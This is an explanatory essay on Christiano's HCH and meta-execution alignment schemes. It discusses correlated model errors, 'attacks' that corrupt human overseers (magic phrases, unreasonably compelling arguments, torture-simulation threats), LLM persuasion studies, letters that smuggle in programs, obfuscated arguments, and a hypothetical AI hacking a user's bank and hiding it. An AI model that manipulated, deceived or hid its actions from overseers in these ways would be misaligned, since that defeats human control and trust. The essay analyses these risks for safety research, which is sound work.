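A commenter asked how anyone could measure *ε* when there are no correct answers to compare with. The respondent said that larger teams with more time can sometimes supply better answers, and that otherwise one would raise *ε* until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. This sets the safety margin by what the system can tolerate, which, the respondent admitted, "isn't amazing". The same commenter also raised a more damaging objection, that only a tiny fraction of all possible questions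 bear on any one claim. Bob may therefore be able to spoil all of them within his limit, in which case Alice can't win even when she is right.

Plain HCH has no Bob, but Hugh can still use the idea by writing his ten questions so that no single answer decides the matter. He would also have to judge how much weight to give ten agreeing answers from copies of himself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing methods of supervising AI by splitting up tasks may fail because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

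### Different people in place of one

A designer could fill the tree with different people, in the hope that each would catch what the others miss. Studies of estimation support this. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) examined repeated guesses by the same person. According to *Averaging the wisdom of crowds* (2017), a summary of the findings, the average of many guesses by one person is hardly ever better than the average of two guesses by different people. Waiting between guesses helps somewhat, which suggests that a tree made from recordings of Hugh on different days would do a little better than one made from a single day.

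Using different language models offers less protection, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice, and this agreement was higher among more accurate models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models and found that the pairs whose writing differed most still shared errors beyond chance, though about half as much as the most similar pairs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions.

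People probably differ from each other more than these models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which one model kept repeating an error, and found that a model from another company kept repeating the same error on only 9.6% of them. (This is compatible with the 60% above, which leaves out every question that either model got right.) But even a small overlap matters in a tree this large. Suppose that three people each have one question in a billion that makes them lapse, and that any two of them share a tenth of these questions. A vote among the three would leave up to 0.3 failures in the tree, compared with about one for a vote among three Hughs.

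For that modest gain, the designer must check the honesty of two more people, and the gain could disappear if either is less reliable than Hugh. The three would also find each other's notes harder to read than three Hughs would. On questions of value, they might vote for something Hugh would reject, and the tree would then no longer describe *his* enlightened judgment. One compromise is to have a mixed group estimate how many deaths the nets prevent, and have Hugh judge how much preventing a death matters compared with a year of school. But someone has to sort the questions into facts and values first, and if that is always Hugh, every copy will sort them with the same blind spots.

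## Questions that corrupt the person who reads them

Adding more voters can't protect against a question that makes every copy of Hugh go wrong, because all the voters read it. Nobody has found such a question, but Christiano and others have considered what one might look like, and researchers have measured how strongly milder messages can influence people.

### What counts as an attack

*Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. Cooperating means being honest with the other person in the conversation, volunteering useful information and following their instructions. A message that makes Hugh hide the price of a malaria net is an attack, but one that gives him the wrong price isn't, because he still tries to help. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so a well-meaning Hugh could write an attack by accident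 and send it to one of his copies.

The rarity of attacks is a poor guide to the danger. Only one code in 10,000 opens a four-digit lock, but a thief with enough time can try them all. Christiano prefers to ask how hard it is to find an input that makes a person behave badly. If finding one would take more work than anything inside or outside the tree can do, it hardly matters how many exist. Security amplification means combining several agents so that such inputs become harder to find. Christiano's main proposal for it is meta-execution, in which no copy reads the whole of a question. Whether any such scheme could succeed depends on how attacks work. Christiano considers attacks that use a magic phrase, an unreasonably compelling argument or an appeal to a broken intuition.

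### A magic phrase

Suppose Hugh fails whenever he reads the words "not playing solitaire". The phrase is Christiano's example, and it stands for anything that affects a reader without giving him a reason. Hugh might read it in a dull report on how villagers spend their evenings. It would trigger the failure without involving his judgement, much as flashing lights trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy. The Hugh above him will notice if he then writes gibberish, but may not notice if he writes a fluent recommendation meant to do harm.

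Hugh can't watch out for the phrase because he doesn't know what it is, and he would have to read it to find out. In a harder version of the example, he fails if he even thinks of the phrase. Someone could show it to him one letter at a time, and he would be safe until he had seen "not playing so", when he might guess the rest and fail.

Phrases like this quite plausibly exist for real people. The brain didn't evolve to withstand every possible input, and people have encountered only a tiny share of them. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 280 characters, the length of a tweet. If only one in 10³⁰⁰ of them would corrupt Hugh, there would still be more than 10¹⁰⁰ dangerous messages. But they would be so rare that a tree that sent a billion random messages would almost certainly never send one. So there may be a vast number of magic phrases that no Hugh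 will ever read unless something searches for them.

### An argument that convinces too well

Hugh's beliefs usually get more accurate after he hears another person's argument. Christiano worries about arguments from something much cleverer than a person, which might convince Hugh of almost anything. Hugh would see a well-organised document whose premises he accepts and whose steps seem to follow, but how convincing it felt would no longer indicate how likely it was to be right. The answer he writes would be articulate and sincere, so it would show none of the usual signs of a lie.

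A Hugh with a false belief may still be cooperative. Suppose the document convinces him that the $100,000 should go to protecting insects. If he says so and explains why, the Hugh above can make up his own mind (though he may have to read the document to do it). But the document might also convince him that the stakes are too high to risk a refusal, and that he should lie and describe the insect charity as a farming project.

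To tell whether an argument persuaded Hugh unreasonably, Christiano suggests having him review a full account of how he came to be convinced and ask whether he *should* have been. If he thinks not, the argument exploited a flaw in him. The test can miss such an argument if it also makes that account look respectable to him, and the account of him checking that account, and so on. Christiano finds it hard to imagine a plainly wrong argument that could do this, and isn't sure that anyone should call an argument unreasonable if it survives every review. That answer might not satisfy Carlsmith's altruist, who couldn't tell whether a novel would enlighten or brainwash her.

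### A question that sets off a bad intuition

Some judgements can't be broken down further. If someone asks Hugh whether a painless death is worse for a child than for an adult, he may have an answer within 20 seconds and no idea where it came from. Long arguments rest on many judgements like this, and most of them may be fine. In Christiano's example of a bad one, a thought experiment about simulations and torture makes a person panic and give an irrational answer.

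Here Hugh sees only a short question, with no argument in it. His snap reaction to the question goes wrong, even though all the reasoning built on that reaction may be logical. Suppose a copy asks ten helpers how much various projects matter. Nine send back sensible numbers, but the tenth panics and reports that one project matters a trillion times more than the rest. Even if the copy multiplies that figure by a tiny chance of success, the panicked answer still determines which project gets the money.

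Nobody can inspect a snap reaction from the inside, but Hugh can test one by putting the question to other copies with the details changed, to see whether the reaction depends on the wording. He can also treat "this felt extraordinarily important" as one piece of evidence rather than as the answer. If the reaction persists after all this, Christiano doubts that there are grounds for calling it a vulnerability, since it might just be one of Hugh's values.

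### Values on unfamiliar ground

Trained AI systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. An image classifier can mistake a bear for a truck after changes to the picture that a person would barely notice. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. Some alignment researchers suspect that human values have the same weakness. Hugh's sense of right and wrong developed among ordinary people facing ordinary choices, and his moral judgments may be more or less random outside that setting. If so, he would behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, not in all but a few, and nobody knows where that region's borders are.

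Suppose Hugh is playing a computer game and finds that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. He has to decide whether he may shut it down. Perhaps he may if he saves the game first, but then it might matter whether he ever plans to resume it. If an identical copy is running on the same machine, he might be free to stop one of the two. Leaving everything running isn't a safe default either, because the computer could perhaps do more good running something else. Even without an adversary, many questions like these will come up in a tree that spends 3 million years on the meaning of "social good".

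The same thing may already happen with charities. Giving to a charity can feel wonderful even when it achieves very little, and some ineffective charities may work like adversarial examples against whatever part of the brain judges how much we are helping.

A natural objection is that Hugh's values can't be wrong about themselves. The classifier is wrong because the animal in the picture really is a bear. But if Hugh finds that he cares more about the creatures in the game than about people, nothing beyond his own values seems able to make this a mistake. He would also be more likely to feel indifferent between two alien situations than to rank them at random.

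One answer is that people already trust some of their values more than others. Hugh has more reason to trust a value he learned as a child, or can defend after long reflection, than a preference caused by a cosmic ray hitting his brain, and random answers in unfamiliar situations seem more like that preference. Another answer is that his values apply to his mental picture of a situation, and a strange enough situation makes that picture unreliable. We can recognise the worst failures without settling this question, because a copy who deceives the Hugh above him has stopped cooperating, whether or not his new values are truly his own.

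The comparison with classifiers may also be too pessimistic. Classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to ones they get right, whereas human reasoning has coped with modern physics and cities of ten million people, both very far from anything our ancestors knew. People can also notice when an argument conflicts with their instincts. If Hugh's grand theory implies that a golden age requires killing a whole class of people, he will instinctively recoil. But this check is unreliable, since argument and instinct can be wrong in the same direction, and movements such as Nazism overrode it in millions of people.

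### Where an attack would come from

The most obvious source of corrupting text is the user's own question. If the real Hugh types a line about malaria nets, there is little risk, but he might also paste in a letter from someone who wants his money. A hostile group with powerful AI could be much more effective than the letter writer by searching for a question that looks innocent to the Hugh at the top but leads some copy far below to a thought that corrupts him.

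The copies of Hugh in the tree also read data, and those who look up the cost of nets will find reports that fundraisers have spent weeks polishing for ordinary donors. But anyone who knew that a billion copies of Hugh were about to read charity reports would have good reason to write one specifically for him.

Even a tree with no enemies and no outside data could produce attacks by searching for convincing answers, without anyone meaning to deceive. Suppose Hugh wants the best possible case for each charity, so his copies write ten million drafts, score each one for how convincing it is, and send up the winner. Suppose also that one draft in a million is unreasonably compelling and outscores every honest one. A Hugh who reads a random draft will almost certainly be fine, but ten million drafts contain about ten of the dangerous ones, so the winner is almost certain to be one of them.

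In an online exchange about AI safety in general, a commenter objected that no "malicious ghost" is trying to exploit the weaknesses in alignment techniques. Topper replied that the adversarial selection comes from "the system itself", and credited the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the best version of the point: when an optimisation process leaves out something you care about, it's likely to push that thing to an extreme. The contest between drafts rewards them for convincing Hugh and leaves out whether they are right. Hugh would willingly reward truth directly, but on a question he can't check, he has little to go on except what convinces him.

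Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran something like this contest on a small scale. At each turn of a political conversation, a language model produced at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this moved people's opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. It also cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for falsehoods. That loss is small, but selecting from many more than a dozen or so replies might reduce accuracy further.

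### Whether a careful tree would meet one

One reason to expect trouble is that the tree explores far more questions than any person has, so it may reach some that make a copy reconsider his goals. A converted copy can slant his answers and also start writing questions meant to corrupt other copies. Such questions are much more dangerous than ones the tree reaches by chance, just as books from someone who wants to convert you are more dangerous than books picked at random from a library.

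Political and religious texts have made people abandon their old goals. Most of those texts were long, and it's harder to imagine a tweet doing the same to a thoughtful person. But a tweet wouldn't have to change Hugh's goals by itself, because it could prompt him to ask another question, and the reply could prompt yet another.

Choosing a level-headed person may be enough protection against ideology, but threats are more worrying. Suppose a copy uses a theorem-proving program to check his model of the world, and it returns a valid proof that, unless he acts in a certain way, someone will simulate him many times over and torture every simulation. He looks for an error and can't find one. Nobody has ever come up with a convincing argument like this, which suggests that they are at least uncommon in the places people have looked. Still, a Hugh who knows he is already a simulated copy would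 probably take the threat more seriously than most of us would.

One proposed defence is a set of rules under which Hugh never runs an open-ended search over possible computations and declines questions about politics or threats. The reasoning is that people have produced few corrupting texts in all of history, so a tree that thinks only in human ways should produce few too. But the rules would make the tree much less useful. For example, a strict Hugh would have to refuse to say how $100,000 could do the most social good, because that question is partly political. Another proposal is to have extra copies read each Hugh's notes and remove any Hugh who shows signs of corruption. This may catch some of them, but the notes may contain the corrupting text, which could corrupt the checkers too.

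A critic of this argument replied that adversarial examples are the wrong thing to worry about. They are almost impossible to eliminate, but they rarely turn up unless something powerful is searching for them, and nothing is searching as long as the tree creates no adversaries. The critic was more concerned about ordinary human habits that strengthen themselves as messages pass from copy to copy. The person who had raised the original concern largely agreed, and admitted assuming that no AI-assisted enemy could reach the tree from outside.

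The reply works well for a tree that only does arithmetic, because a copy who divides $100,000 by the price of a net isn't selecting texts for their power over Hugh. It works less well for a tree that compares thousands of moral arguments and keeps the most convincing, because that tree is selecting texts for their power over Hugh, even if every copy in it means well.

### How far a conversation moves people

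The closest thing to data on attacks comes from experiments in which language models try to change people's minds. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The average conversation moved them 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, and people who initially disagreed 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of the factual claims in those most persuasive conversations were inaccurate.

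A single 200-word message shifted people's views by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as a conversation with the same model. This matters for the tree's design because plain HCH allows one message each way, while strong HCH allows a long exchange.

Human experts are less persuasive than AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to a model, against 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The models' advantage seems to come from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length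 and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people were very bad at telling which speakers had made things up.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for voters but not for Hugh, because a copy sends his answer before the effect fades. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, almost exactly the time Ought gives each copy.

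Persuasion also changed how much people gave to charity. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

An attack written for Hugh could exploit everything there is to know about him, particularly if another Hugh wrote it. Evidence is mixed on how much personal information adds to persuasion. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 82% higher than in debates between humans, with a margin of error from 26% to 161%. Without that information, the odds were 21% higher, which could have been chance. In the far larger 2025 experiments,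 giving models personal details added less than half a point on average. But those details, such as age, party and a short explanation of the person's view, are very little compared with a recording of someone's whole mind.

### Images made to fool machines

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image changes that fool classifiers also influence people. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph, each with tiny changes that pushed neural networks towards a different wrong answer. They might be asked, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat, with no time limit. In one experiment with 389 participants, when the changes were smallest (at most 2 brightness levels out of 255), people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, compared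 with the 50% expected from guessing. A network that wasn't used to make the pictures chose it 85% of the time.

An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that the agreement fell to near chance under better controls. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking different questions about the same pair of pictures, and people's choices changed with the question. So the effect looks real, but it is tiny, and people still made few mistakes when simply asked what a picture showed.

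Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers, calls targeted manipulation one of his largest fears about AI in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He takes the result as a sign that strong manipulations of neural networks may carry over to the brain to some degree. That is a big step from the effect they found, such as an omelette looking very slightly more like a cat. But the changes were designed to fool machines, and it's surprising that they affected people at all.

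### From small averages to a decisive attack

People can change their minds about a policy and remain perfectly honest. None of these experiments measured whether participants became less truthful or less helpful afterwards, so they don't show what an attack does. An average also hides how the effect is spread, since a shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points or that one person in ten moved 100.

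Even if the experimenters had looked for corruption among the 76,977 participants and found none, the true rate could still be as high as one in 26,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a tree with 1.1 billion copies would contain about 43,000 corrupted ones. This estimate also assumes that the tree's messages are like those in the experiments. If the tree selects messages for their effect on Hugh, we can infer very little from the rate among ordinary messages. Similarly, when Veerabadran and colleagues turned a perturbation upside down before adding it to a picture, it lost most of its effect on image classifiers, although its size was unchanged. A classifier tested only with upside-down perturbations would therefore seem very robust.

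Other findings suggest that a decisive attack may not exist. In the 2025 experiments, training with ten times as much computing power was associated with only 1.6 points more persuasion, so persuasion looks unlikely to grow steadily from nudging people to controlling them. Some theories of communication also hold that there are hard limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. The most persuasive methods all relied on giving people information, which a careful reader with enough time can check.

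Still, all these experiments had to use people who remember what happened to them. An attacker with an exact copy of Hugh could try a message, restore the copy to its starting state, change a word and try again, a billion times. A designer could use the same method to test Hugh before building the tree, but even if the designer found no attack, a more powerful search might.

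## Splitting questions so that nobody reads a whole attack

If nobody knows which messages would corrupt Hugh, a designer can try to keep every copy from reading enough of any message to be corrupted by it. In meta-execution, Christiano's scheme for doing this, even the copy at the top doesn't read the user's question. He gets a short message in which labels, like the pointers in strong HCH, stand for parts of the question, and he can pass a label on without reading what it stands for.

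### One sentence in pieces

Wei Dai, a persistent critic of Christiano's plans, asked him how this would work on a single sentence, slightly shortened here: "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still." Their exchange is in the comments on Wei Dai's 2018 post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*

The first copy reads a request for the meaning of "the sentence with list of words [1]", without opening the label. He tries all ten places to cut the list in two. For each cut, he asks one helper what the left part could mean and how plausible each meaning is, and asks another the same about the right part. The helpers split their own lists the same way, down to single words. A copy who opens a label and finds the word "still" reports that it can mean "motionless", "even now" or "a device for making whisky".

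Other copies then put the meanings back together. With the cut after "class", the left part is described as "a noun phrase that refers to [2]" and the right part as "a verb phrase that says its subject has the property [3]". A fresh copy reads only these two descriptions and replies that together they probably claim that [2] has the property [3]. He does this without learning that the sentence is about children. More copies judge how plausible the claim is, for instance by asking what would follow from it or how else a speaker might have put it. The first copy returns the most plausible meaning.

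Wei Dai picked the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. Christiano's split finds the reading in which only some of the undisciplined children were restless. He thought the tree would have to go much deeper to find the other reading, in which the undisciplined children in general tended to be restless, and might need to search a very large database for similar sentences.

If every helper tries every cut, a sentence of *n* words needs 3ⁿ⁻¹ copies just to ask about the pieces. The short version would need 59,049, and the full 20-word sentence about 1.16 billion, slightly more than the whole ten-level tree. (If copies could look up answers that others had already given, they would need to ask about each of the full sentence's 210 different pieces only once.) Christiano intends to split things in stages. One group of copies can split sentences into words, and a group made of such groups can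 split a long letter into sentences.

Suppose the letter contains "not playing solitaire", the phrase that makes Hugh fail when he reads it. One copy reads "not", another "playing" and another "solitaire", and the copies above them work with a claim that [2] isn't doing [3], so nobody reads the whole phrase. A copy might still write it himself while rewording something, so Christiano suggests that copies vary what they write at random. An attacker would then have to create a situation in which a copy is likely to write those exact words despite the random variation, which is probably much harder than putting them in a letter. Voting can handle the occasional copy who writes them by chance.

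### Why splitting might be enough

Christiano's argument for security compares the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, *k*ᴬ, with the complexity of questions too simple to split further, *k*⁰. If *k*ᴬ is greater than *k*⁰, and the tree can split anything above *k*⁰ into simpler pieces, then it can keep splitting an attack until every piece is simpler than *k*ᴬ and therefore harmless. So an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on Hugh. A group made of such groups should be harder still to attack, and repeating this should eventually make finding an attack take more work than anyone can do.

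He lists five things that the argument needs:

1. a procedure for splitting questions;
2. a suitable measure of complexity;
3. an argument that every question above *k*⁰ splits into strictly simpler ones;
4. an argument that every question below *k*⁰ is safe;
5. an argument that the group is corrigible if all its members are.

Meta-execution is his candidate for the procedure. He considers it an open question whether a group of corrigible members is itself corrigible. He sketched some mathematics for the rest, but he doesn't fully trust it.

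### How complex a question is

Christiano imagines asking a person to come up with questions at random. Now and then the person types random letters or asks about something in their own life. Half the time, they think of a random question, imagine someone answering it by splitting it up, and pick one of the smaller questions. If *µ*(*Q*) is the probability that this produces the question *Q*, the complexity of *Q* is

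*k*(*Q*) = −log *µ*(*Q*)

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and each additional bit halves a question's probability. "What time is it?" is longer than "qzxvjwkpyt" but much less complex in this sense, because people ask it all the time.

Now suppose Hugh splits *Q* into *N* smaller questions, one of which is *Q*′. Other questions could have led to *Q*′ too, so call all its possible parents *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on. The imagined person uses the splitting method half the time, starts from the parent *Qᵢ* with probability *µ*(*Qᵢ*), and picks *Q*′ out of its *N* pieces with probability 1/*N*. Adding up over all the parents gives

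*µ*(*Q*′) > Σ*µ*(*Qᵢ*) / 2*N*

The left side is larger because the person might also think of *Q*′ in some other way.

*Q*′ is simpler than *Q* if it is more likely to come up. The formula guarantees this as long as *Q* accounts for at most 1/(2*N*) of the total probability of the possible parents, which means that someone who sees only *Q*′ and guesses that it came from *Q* has at most one chance in 2*N* of being right. With 16 smaller questions, that is one chance in 32, or 2⁵, so each must leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent. Leaving out more makes it simpler still. If 1,000 equally likely questions could all have led to *Q*′, it leaves out about 10 bits and is at least 5 bits simpler than its parent.

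In Christiano's example, "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. "What does it cost to get a malaria net to a household?" could also come from many parent questions, since ministries, charities and journalists might all need to know. A helper would want to know that Hugh is asking because he is deciding how to invest $100,000 for the most social good. But if Hugh adds this, hardly any other parent question could have led to his, and the formula no longer shows that the question is simpler than the one he started with.

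Christiano says "there's no way that this is the right definition". He thinks a better one would need the links between questions and their parts to form a small-set expander, which roughly means that no small cluster of questions leads mostly back to itself. If questions about simulated torture split mainly into other questions about simulated torture, each piece has only rare parents, so the sum in the formula is small, and splitting might go on for a long time without reaching anything simple. Attacks also seem most likely on strange topics like this.

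### Where the safe questions end

For the fourth requirement, Christiano asks how many random questions one would have to try before finding an attack on a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who has heard about every danger anyone can think of. Christiano feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random questions to contain no attack, and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰. He isn't sure where between those numbers the first attacks would appear.

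In bits, these figures are about 27 and 100. English carries very roughly one bit per character, so 27 bits is a phrase of about five words, and 100 bits is about the length of Wei Dai's full sentence, which has 105 characters. Christiano wouldn't count on every one of 10³⁰ questions of that length being harmless, though an ordinary one needn't be dangerous. At 5 bits a level, a tree would need 15 levels to get from 100 bits down to 27.

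The same scale measures how hard someone has searched for a question. Picking the best of ten million drafts, as in the contest between cases for charities, applies about 23 bits of selection. If one random question in 10⁸ is an attack, the winner of such a contest could have about a 10% chance of being an attack.

A dedicated red team, a group hired to look for weaknesses, could test part of this. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, for 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, so ten people produce 2 million. Christiano suspects that even a little deliberate searching would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times more often than random sampling, which would make the team's 2 million questions equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random ones. He concludes that the team could easily check whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. He would be surprised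 if it found one that worked on a careful person, and if it did, he thinks the person could probably learn to resist it.

Such a test would be well worth doing, but passing it wouldn't show that the ten-level tree is free of attacks. If 100 million random questions contain no attack, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100 million, at 95% confidence. A tree that asks 1.1 billion questions could then contain about 33 attacks. Some questions nine levels down may also be ones that nobody would think to test.

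### Abilities that don't survive splitting

Christiano proposed meta-execution as a route to security in October 2016, just after spending part of a summer trying it out in a programming project, which made him more optimistic about it. He later added a note that, although he still found the basic approach plausible, meta-execution "on its own can't work". He didn't explain why in the note, but a likely reason is that people can do some things only with the whole input in front of them, a problem he discusses elsewhere and credits to Wei Dai.

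Translation is the standard example of a task that splitting makes harder. Suppose Hugh learned good French from thousands of sentences and their meanings, but can't explain most of what he knows. He can use that knowledge only by reading a French sentence and noticing what English comes to mind. If each copy may see only a word or two, a tree of a billion fluent French speakers will translate worse than one of them could alone. Christiano says that with enough splitting, the group may not know French at all and can only suggest consulting a dictionary.

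Christiano also gave a case where splitting may not help because there is nothing to understand. Suppose someone seals a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a box, and the tree can only choose inputs and watch the outputs. At some point it has to guess and check. But trying many candidates and keeping whatever works might also select an attack by accident, so he wants to keep such searches to a minimum.

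Christiano proposes to go on splitting and accept the loss. In effect, this replaces Hugh with an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions. One person could write the answers in a table in about 5,000 years, at 30 seconds an answer, and Hugh would no longer be needed. If a large enough group of such overseers can still work out anything that a clever group could, the table is a small "core" for reasoning. The overseers would lack facts and skills, but they could look them up or work them out again. Assuming the overall plan works, Christiano thinks a core that people understand explicitly is about as likely as a messy one learned from humans.

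In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether a big enough team of people could work through any line of reasoning, however complicated, and suggests that the whole approach depends on the answer. Some reasoning might give correct results and still be beyond human understanding. His proposed test is whether the group is better informed than any particular simpler computation. A group would fail if it couldn't find out the information about French contained in an ordinary translation program.

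### Whether good intentions come apart too

Wei Dai argues that the group may lose Hugh's wish to help in the same way it loses his French. This would be more serious, because it would defeat the purpose. Whenever Hugh splits a task, he has to work out what the request means, decide how to do it, and do it in a way that helps the person who asked and leaves them in control. Christiano had accepted that the group would become less competent, but Wei Dai thinks it would also get worse at understanding requests and at being corrigible.

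Wei Dai's evidence is mostly introspection. Trying to be corrigible seems to involve modelling the user, interpreting the request in light of that model, and then weighing the request against the user's morals and the need to keep the user in control. People do all of this with knowledge and judgement they can't spell out. A copy who sees three words and two labels can't apply that knowledge and may not even realise that a request is ambiguous. The group would therefore take everything too literally and have little common sense about what people want.

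Alex Zhu gave a more everyday example of knowledge like this. A very awkward friend goes on dates with slips of paper in his pocket, and when he can't think of a reply, he pulls one out and reads from it. It's easy to explain why he shouldn't do that, but much harder to explain what's wrong with it well enough to stop him making similar mistakes. Zhu worried that a person's judgement would be badly distorted if it had to pass through many well-meaning assistants who lacked this kind of understanding. In an ideal tree, every copy of Hugh has this understanding, but meta-execution gives him no chance to use it.

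The group could try to learn from other people what being helpful involves. Wei Dai replies that showing an outside person a large chunk of material may corrupt that person, and the group would then learn a corrupted idea of helpfulness. Showing only small chunks would lose the same knowledge as before.

Christiano answered that misunderstanding a user doesn't make an AI incorrigible. In an example they discussed, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI hacks into the user's bank without realising that the user would think this wrong. He called that a failure of competence, and probably an easy one to avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid what it was doing *because* it knew the user would object. Deception is deliberate, and he thinks a group can reliably avoid it even if the group often misunderstands people. He hoped that such a group would understand people better as it grew,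 but he agreed that a small core of reasoning couldn't reliably detect ambiguities.

This reply seems right about what "corrigible" should mean, but it promises less. Wei Dai had reasonably taken Christiano's earlier description of a corrigible system to require at least a human's ability to understand people. Christiano explained that he had meant a system that helps as well as it can, whatever its abilities. Wei Dai added a note to the post saying that it used the word differently. Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how the scheme could work. A tree that meets Christiano's standard won't plot against Hugh, but it might still empty his bank account by mistake while trying to help him.

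### Preparing Hugh in advance

William Saunders, another alignment researcher, described a trade-off in how much each copy sees. If copies see a lot, the group can be competent, but something it reads may turn it against the user. If they see very little, the group may stay well-meaning but do harm by mistake. Saunders didn't know whether any amount in between would keep the group both competent enough and well-meaning enough.

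But the size limit applies only to what a copy reads on the job. Hugh can prepare beforehand for as long as he needs, with ordinary books and colleagues. Saunders suggested training him in AI safety, writing a manual on how questions can go wrong when split, and having a red team try to get him to make mistakes. It would then be enough for a community of researchers with plenty of time to teach Hugh and his helpers how to notice an ambiguity together, even if someone with only 15 minutes would miss it.

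Wei Dai doubted that this leaves Hugh much to do. If Hugh can't use his own feel for language or people, the manual has to tell him every step, and he becomes a "human transistor" running somebody else's program, which the designers might as well run on a computer. Christiano replied that a person can do far more with a small input than any rule written by hand. His example was the phrase "something you design for the present". A copy who sees only these words can say that one possible meaning is something to be used while someone is designing it. He can do that because he knows English, without knowing who wrote the phrase or why.

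The reply is convincing for short phrases. It gives less evidence about whether Hugh's sense of what another person would mind can be split into pieces that small, and nobody in the exchange tried to split a question of that kind completely.

Mistakes would also be hard to trace. Wei Dai pointed out that a programmer who gets a bad translation from a piece of software can check whether the result of each step makes sense. Copies who never see a whole sentence can't do this. Saunders suggested starting from the correct translation and asking, at each step down the tree, how the helpers' answers would have had to differ. That may work if someone supplies the correct translation, but it won't help with the first question that the tree misreads and nobody checks.

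### Harmless steps in a harmful program

Another critic argued that the group could go wrong even if no copy does. Meta-execution is Turing complete, which means that with enough copies it can carry out any computation. Suppose a letter to the tree contains a long list of rules, such as "if the symbol is 3, write 7 and go to rule 12". Each copy applies one rule, which wouldn't corrupt it, but together the copies might run a program written by the letter's sender and return whatever the sender wanted.

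Hugh could refuse to follow rules found in a letter, but software designers have often failed to prevent similar problems. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of such cases, holds that almost any sufficiently complex system will accidentally allow arbitrary computation unless someone carefully designs it not to, and that attackers can use the accidental parts against the rest. Saunders added that small inputs may make this worse. A person who read the whole letter would see at once that it was a program, whereas a copy who sees one rule has no reason to be suspicious. So the scheme may protect each copy but make the tree as a whole easier to attack.

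### An argument that passes every inspection

Meta-execution has copies check a persuasive document in pieces. One copy might see only "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?", while others would look at an outline of these checks to judge whether to believe the conclusion. If a step fooled the copy who checked it, splitting that step further might expose the trick, and a more abstract outline might help if the first one misled the copies who read it.

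If an unreasonably compelling argument survived every such review, it would limit how secure the tree could become, because an attack would never be harder to find than that argument, however many times a designer built groups out of groups. Christiano takes success at every level as strong evidence that an argument convinces people for good reasons. That is fair for an argument someone comes across by chance, but success would be much weaker evidence if something had searched through an enormous number of arguments for one that passes every inspection.

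### A flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a less exotic problem, the obfuscated argument, which came out of work on debates between AI systems with a human judge. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through so many steps, each of which looks fine on inspection, that even an expert who is sure the conclusion is false can't point to the mistake.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She splits the numbers from 2 up to its square root into a million ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Exactly one of these million claims is false. Her opponent, Bob, can quickly show that the number isn't prime by using a test that doesn't need to find its divisors. But if he has to say which range contains the divisor, he can only guess, with a one-in-a-million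 chance of being right.

A judge has no good rule for this situation. If Alice wins whenever Bob can't find a mistake, she can win with false claims, but if she loses whenever her argument is too long for him to check, she'll also lose with many true ones.

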